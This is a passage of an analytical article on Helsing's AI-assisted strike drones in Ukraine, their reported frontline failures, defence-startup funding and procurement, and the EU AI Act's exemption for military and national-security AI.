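The crew's task was to destroy Russian supply routes. A reconnaissance team normally tells the pilot where to fly, but the HX-2 can also find targets itself. The pilot confirms the target the software picked, and the drone completes the attack on its own. According to the crew's commander, the software can't detect whether a target is already destroyed.

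On the day of DW's visit, the motor failed to start on the catapult, and the drone had trouble connecting to its ground station. It took off on the second attempt, but the sky had clouded over, the pilot struggled to navigate and the crew called off the mission. On the next deployment, after the reporter had left, the crew hit a truck. The soldiers showed DW a video of the strike and attributed the success to better weather.

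The crew sends its complaints directly to Helsing through a support chat, and the commander expected company representatives to visit soon to look at faults that the soldiers did not want to make public. Oleksandr Karpyuk, the unit's senior sergeant, said the older HF-1 had also done badly at first, but Helsing responded to feedback and the improved drone had hit more than 50% of its targets around Pokrovsk. Helsing said it was adapting the HX-2 to conditions at the front, especially to Russian jamming, which keeps changing.

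Combat use then became part of the sales pitch. In January 2026, Helsing (2026) stated that the HX-2 had passed frontline tests, that Ukraine had approved it for use, and that the unit that tested it wanted over 1,000 more. The German armed forces also became a customer later that year.

### Reported failures and Helsing's reply

Helsing made that statement in reply to a Bloomberg story about a German defence ministry presentation from November 2025. According to Kyiv Post, the presentation recorded that only 25% of the HX-2s in one regiment's frontline tests had launched. Ukraine had also left about 40% of the HF-1s it had received in storage. According to the presentation, both models lacked the AI they were supposed to have for target recognition, guidance in flight and the final approach. Three of Bloomberg's sources also said that jamming cut the link between drone and operator, as European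 Pravda's *Media* (2026) reported. Militarnyi's *WELT* summarised a separate report by the German newspaper Die Welt, which put the HX-2's hit rate in Ukraine at 35%.

Helsing denied that the HX-2 often failed at takeoff and said it did not know of the presentation. It said that more than six Ukrainian units had asked to order the HX-2 and that the drone had hit its target in all or nearly all military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. The defence ministry said its leadership had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation.

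Some of these claims may be compatible. If a unit takes 100 drones to the front, 25 launch and 20 hit a target, the hit rate is 80% of the drones that flew but only 20% of those the unit brought. A manufacturer can truthfully publish the 80% figure even though a commander has to plan around 20%. Several of Bloomberg's sources blamed the failed launches on the catapult, which would not affect a drone's accuracy once it was in the air. Drones on test ranges in Kenya also don't face Russian jamming.

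The unused HF-1s are harder to dismiss. Germany pays for these drones, so an order is weak evidence that Ukrainian soldiers want them. Soldiers who leave a free weapon in storage probably have something better, although an army may also keep some in reserve.

The reports date from early in the HX-2's use, and the drone may have improved since. By March the crew near Pokrovsk was using AI to find targets, a feature the presentation had listed as missing. In October an industry source said in *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) that Ukraine had flown thousands of missions with the HX-2 in a year. Units near Donetsk valued it because it does not need Starlink satellites, whose signals Russia jams there. But the source spoke of "our end-users", which suggests a connection to the seller. Earlier in 2026 Helsing had told DW that too few HX-2s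 had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment, and it did not answer DW's question about the current hit rate.

### What combat use proves

A drone that hits a truck behind Russian lines has worked in real weather, with tired operators, against an enemy trying to stop it. No test range can reproduce all of these conditions, and the faults soldiers report are probably the most useful information a manufacturer gets.

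A successful strike doesn't show how often the drone succeeds, which depends on the number of launches, aborted flights and misses as well as hits. The manufacturer has reason to keep those numbers private because it wants to sell the drone, and the army because it doesn't want Russia to learn which weapons fail and why. Results also go out of date as engineers change the drone and the enemy changes its jamming. A product that works in Donetsk may also need new training data to recognise vehicles in a Baltic forest.

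The same caution applies to UFORCE, the other great success of 2026. Ukrainians run the company from London, and it makes drones and robots for land, sea and air. It grew out of a merger of nine companies. In March it raised $50 million at a valuation of just over $1 billion, according to *Uforce raises $50M at a $1B+ valuation* (Lunden, 2026). On 12 November UFORCE (2026) announced that it had raised another $700 million at a valuation of $6 billion, about six times the March figure, to produce more of what it called "combat-proven defence systems".

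UFORCE can cite far more combat experience than Helsing. The Next Web's *Ukraine says robots seized enemy territory for the first time* reported more than 150,000 combat missions and linked the company to an operation in which, according to President Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukrainian forces took ground using only robots and drones. The number of missions is good evidence that soldiers find the machines usable, but it doesn't show how many missions achieved their aim or how much the machines' performance depended on AI rather than skilled pilots.

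### The companies and the fund in Heikkilä's article

The French aerospace company Safran bought Preligens in 2024 for €220 million. The investors got their money out, but the purchase added to the dominance of large contractors that Guérin had criticised.

Faculty stayed in defence. In January 2025 Warner, its chief executive, published a blog post that described such work as a "moral obligation".

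The American companies have grown much larger. Investors valued Anduril at $30.5 billion in June 2025. In the same month, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI. That sale is weak evidence of military demand, because Meta wanted Scale's data business and chief executive for its own AI models.

Twenty-four allies now back the NATO Innovation Fund, two more than in 2022. It invests in startups directly and through other venture funds. One of its companies, the Portuguese drone manufacturer Tekever, was valued at more than £1 billion in May 2025, as the NATO Innovation Fund (2025) announced. The fund has also had to deal with the slow procurement that Heikkilä described. In early 2025 it hired John Ridge as "chief adoption officer" to help governments use what startups produce. A year later Ridge was still calling on defence ministries to make it easier for startups to compete for contracts,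 and warned that investment alone would not strengthen Europe's defences.

### Whether armies buy faster

Drone procurement has become faster. German lawmakers used to be wary of armed drones, but they held a decisive vote on 25 February 2026, and the armed forces planned to receive their first HX-2s before the end of the year. The army wants to equip its brigade in Lithuania with attack drones from Helsing and its competitor Stark in 2027 (Höller, 2026, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*). That is quick for an industry where contracts can span decades. Deborah Fairlamb, who invests in Ukrainian defence companies, told Sifted that procurement had also sped up in Ukraine.

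Elsewhere, investors have made the delay easier to survive, though it remains. INDUSTRIEMAGAZIN's *3,4 Milliarden Euro gegen die alte Rüstungsindustrie* described how Helsing uses private money to develop weapons before any state has ordered them. With $1.8 billion in new funding, the company can afford to wait for a ministry to place an order. Smaller companies can't, and the NATO Innovation Fund (2025) found that many also struggled to borrow from banks, some of which still exclude defence companies.

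Private funding benefits taxpayers because investors lose their money if nobody buys the weapon, but critics worry about what those investors will want in return. In a 2024 paper for the Costs of War project at Brown University, the anthropologist Roberto González argued that the demands of venture capital and large technology companies were reshaping the American arms industry. Investors need to sell their shares at a profit within several years, and so far few have managed to. Nexithon Technologies counted 21 sales and stock market listings of defence startups across NATO and allied countries in 2025, more than in earlier years but few for an industry that has raised so much money. A company valued at $18 billion therefore has to win very large orders, and its investors have a strong incentive to press governments to place them.

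Helsing's record partly supports González's argument, since Germany paid for thousands of drones before anyone knew how well they worked at the front. It also partly supports the companies' position, because soldiers found the faults within months and the HF-1 improved. A slower process might have delivered a better drone, but one designed to resist a kind of jamming that Russia no longer used.

Faster buying would be easier to defend if governments published their own test results. The HX-2 and Stark's Virtus passed live-fire trials in Germany in November 2026, but the procurement office did not disclose how many shots it fired or how many hit, Höller reported.

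## The EU AI Act's exemption for military AI

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, sets stricter duties for riskier uses. It will require the makers of many civilian systems to produce the kind of evidence that Germany's procurement office did not make public. Negotiators agreed on the Act's content in December 2023, and within days Heikkilä (2023) explained the deal in *Five things you need to know about the EU’s new AI Act*, published in MIT Technology Review.

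Heikkilä described the Act as a law to reduce harm in areas where AI most threatens fundamental rights, such as health care, education, border surveillance and public services. High-risk systems would need measures to reduce risk, good data, better documentation and human oversight. Border surveillance is a civilian task, but a company that makes military drones might easily sell them for that purpose too.

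Heikkilä's first takeaway in the MIT Technology Review article was that the Act would impose binding rules on an industry that had relied on promises. She warned that "tech companies can decide to change their AI ethics policies at any time". Fourteen months later, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. The Act could not replace that pledge because it does not apply to weapons.

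### What "exclusively" covers

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems to the extent that they are supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It also excludes systems outside the EU whose output is used inside it exclusively for those purposes, such as American software that analyses images abroad for a European army.

The reasons for the exemption are in *Recital 24* of the Act, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles. Recitals guide courts in reading a law but create no duties by themselves. According to this one, the exemption depends on the purpose of each use, so a product does not automatically keep it when it passes to a new customer.

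| What happens to the system | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells it to an army, which uses it only for defence | No |
| Someone later uses it for policing, rescue or another civilian purpose | Yes, to the later use |
| A company sells it for both military and civilian purposes | Yes, although military use stays exempt |
| A company sells it for civilian purposes and an army later uses it for defence | Not to the army's use |

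The exemption depends on what the AI is used for, regardless of the type of organisation using it. A private company that analyses drone footage for an army's operations is as exempt as the army itself. But if soldiers use a targeting drone's camera to look for flood victims, the purpose is humanitarian and the Act applies, even if they go back to targeting the next day. Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, says in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) that even brief civilian use is enough for the Act to apply.

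The European Commission tells the public that the exemption is for systems "exclusively designed" for these purposes. That is misleading, because a system designed for an army loses the exemption when the police use it for ordinary law enforcement.

### How the exemption grew

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, excluded only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. ECNL (2022), a European centre that works on the law affecting civil society groups, pointed out that this left much open. For example, it asked whether a peacekeeping force that used software to identify people at a distance and read their emotions would be using it for a military purpose, and whether the answer would change if a civilian team on an EU mission used the same software.

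Governments wanted a wider exclusion and added defence and national security to it in the Council, where they negotiate EU laws. According to CEPA's *Landmark AI Deal*, France led the governments that insisted on a broad military exemption, while members of the European Parliament wanted strict limits. eucrim's *Parliament and Council Reach Provisional Agreement on World's First AI Rules* summarised the December 2023 deal as excluding military and defence systems and, separately, leaving national powers over national security untouched. The final text keeps the clause on national powers and also names national security in the exclusion.

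The word "defence" probably changed the exemption little, but "national security" extended it to intelligence services and perhaps some police work, most of which has nothing to do with war.

Another change narrowed the exemption by removing the mention of development. Under the 2021 wording, a manufacturer could have argued that a system developed for an army stayed exempt after the police bought it, but that argument fails under the final wording.

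### From a military drone to the border police

If a company trains software to find people and vehicles in drone video and sells it to an army, the Act requires nothing of the company at that point. The company does not have to assess risks, record where its training footage came from, build in automatic logging or design the system so that people can oversee it. The army may choose to require some of this in its contract.

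The border police then buy the same software to detect people crossing at night. The Act lists detecting people in border control as a high-risk use, so the system would probably count as high-risk. The company would have to do everything it had skipped, declare that the system complies with the law and register it. The police would have to train staff to oversee the system, keep its logs and assess its effect on fundamental rights. If the police got the software from the army instead of the company, they would be responsible for its compliance under Recital 24.

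A mountain rescue service would probably have far fewer legal duties than a border agency using the same software. The Act's high-risk list covers software that decides which emergency calls get help first, but it doesn't mention searches for missing hikers.

By the time a military system is sold to the police, some of the evidence of how it was developed may not exist or may be secret. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Besliu that regulators who first see a system at this stage cannot fully examine how its developers collected data, trained the model or chose their assumptions. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX warned that systems trained under military conditions might not meet EU standards. For example, the training footage may be classified or show people who never agreed to its use.

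The designers' choices matter as much as the data. Detection software reports a person only when its confidence passes a set threshold. An army using it to pick targets should set the threshold high, because a false alarm may kill someone, while a rescue service needs it low, because a missed hiker may die. If the company did not record how it chose the threshold, a new customer may not realise that it is wrong for the job. The software may also perform badly in unfamiliar terrain, as Shaya's experiments with radar images of vehicles showed.

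The company can fix much of this. It can test the finished software on new footage from the border, publish the error rates and, if necessary, retrain the model on data it is free to document. The police would learn more about the software's performance from these tests than from the original files. But the tests would not show whether the company had the right to use the old footage, and they would reveal only the faults someone thought to look for.

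There is little evidence so far of how often European products make this move. Besliu gives the example of HENSOLDT, a German defence company whose mission computers can connect military sensors to the electronics of civilian aircraft. HENSOLDT said nobody had used the computers or sensors for civilian purposes. It gave no substantive answer about its part in FaRADAI, an €18 million EU-funded project on military AI that works with little data. Besliu also found that neither HENSOLDT nor the Spanish company Indra had explained what stops data and tools from passing between their military and civilian work.

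### Who should check military AI

The main legal defence of the exemption is Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Finabel (2026), an organisation that promotes cooperation between European armies, considers the exemption justified on this ground. It also accepts the argument in Recital 24 of the AI Act that international law is the better framework for military activities.

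The treaty argument is weaker if governments can decide for themselves what counts as national security. Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist who covered the negotiations, said in Tech Policy Press' *Europe Advances its AI Act* that the exemption was much broader than the treaties' idea of national security. Bertuzzi said countries like France did not want to be constrained.

Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the exemption conflicts with the case law of the EU Court of Justice. In 2020, the court held that EU law applied when a government made telecoms companies hand over data to its intelligence agencies. By that reasoning, EU law could still govern a private supplier's duties when its customer is a spy agency. A future ruling might narrow the exemption, although lawmakers are presumably free to regulate less than the treaties allow. Verfassungsblog also doubts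 that anyone can clearly separate national security, which the Act excludes, from public security, which it covers. Border police could try to use that uncertainty to claim the exemption.

Secrecy is a more practical argument for the exemption. A regulator who inspected the drone company's training footage might learn where an army flies and what it can see. The European Union (2024) made a similar exception in its Cyber Resilience Act, which leaves out products made only for defence and those specifically designed to process classified information. But secrecy is a reason to choose inspectors carefully, not to do without them. GAO already audits the Pentagon's AI programmes, and a national parliament in Europe could give its audit office the same task.

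Under the Act, companies assess their own compliance for most high-risk uses, including most in border control, and the authorities can demand the documents later. These checks are less intrusive than the phrase "civilian audit" suggests, and an equivalent for defence could leave the documents with the ministry.

Some people who want armies to adopt AI object instead that the exemption protects armies too little. Cheverton (2025), in *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense*, warned that relying on exemptions would probably be "ineffective at best" and could limit what allied forces gain from AI. Armies buy much of their AI from companies that also have civilian customers, and those companies build their products to civilian rules. A startup that sells the same drone to soldiers and firefighters has to comply with the Act, while a competitor that sells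 only to soldiers does not. This gives small companies a reason to avoid civilian customers or make two versions of a product.

Many critics worry more about surveillance at home than about weapons. Prabu and Wisniak (2026), in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, argue that biometric surveillance and software that scores people as risks remain largely unregulated when a government invokes national security. ECNL found the finished Act "riddled with far-reaching exceptions", according to Computer Weekly's *EU’s AI Act fails to protect the rule of law*. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement Spotlight Spring 2026* (2026) objects that the exemption bundles two very different problems.

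Recital 24 supports that objection. It points to international law as the alternative to the Act for military activities, but for national security it cites only the powers, needs and rules of the member states. An air strike is subject to the laws of war, but an intelligence service that scans faces at a demonstration in peacetime is not. Data protection and human rights law may still limit what the service does, but neither requires the same technical records as the Act. Exempting weapons is considerably easier to justify than exempting domestic surveillance, and lawmakers could have treated the two separately.

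### What still binds military AI in Europe

The laws of war apply to an attack whether or not the attackers use AI. Commanders must distinguish fighters from civilians, take precautions and call off attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. All EU countries have also joined a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 of that protocol requires a government to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances.

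The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint research and development of military equipment, cannot support weapons that international law prohibits. It also cannot support lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over the selection and attack of human targets, although it may pay for defences against such weapons.

These rules concern whether a weapon or an attack is lawful, while the AI Act's duties concern how a company built and tested its product and what records it kept. The government reviews its own purchases and does not have to publish the result, so a drone could pass a legal review without anyone outside the defence ministry seeing its error rate. Software that only recommends targets may not be reviewed at all if a ministry does not consider it a weapon or a method of warfare.

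Gambula told Besliu that procurement, certification and operating standards are effectively mandatory for defence systems, so military AI is not ungoverned. Each government sets and enforces these standards for itself, however, and Slijper doubted that they would be enough for systems that keep changing after delivery. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2025), a network of research institutes, saw a "chasm" between the high-level principles for military AI and their use in practice.

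The Defence Fund's influence is also limited. A Commission spokesperson told Besliu that the Fund is an instrument for research and development and "does not go further than that". No EU institution tracks an AI system after its project ends. Gambula said national sovereignty prevents the EU from supervising such systems centrally, as the Pentagon does. The Fund's conditions also do not apply to weapons that companies such as Helsing develop with investors' money alone.

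### The position in late 2026

The exemption's wording has not changed since 2024, but the rules for civilian systems now start later. The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, duties for high-risk uses such as policing and border control apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. The official reasons are that technical standards were late and that member states were slow to set up the bodies that supervise and assess compliance.

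The delay affects military products that are also sold to civilian customers. If the border police bought the drone software today and its design did not change significantly, the software would not have to meet the high-risk requirements until 2 August 2030, the deadline for older systems that public authorities use. Until then, the police would mainly have to respect the Act's bans, such as the one on predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime. Most of those bans have applied since February 2025.

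The EU has produced guidance on military AI. The German Marshall Fund's *From Divergence to Cooperation* describes a white paper from Brussels on responsible and trustworthy AI for defence, which refers to NATO's voluntary principles. The white paper does not bind armies or their suppliers. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) noted that some experts expect the Act to influence later debates on military AI even though it excludes military use.

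In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment proposed an EU-wide framework for dual-use AI, which has both civilian and military uses, with common criteria for deciding which systems have potential security or defence applications. Such a framework could require the drone company to keep its records from the start, before the police became a customer. Armies would still be responsible for checking software that only they use.
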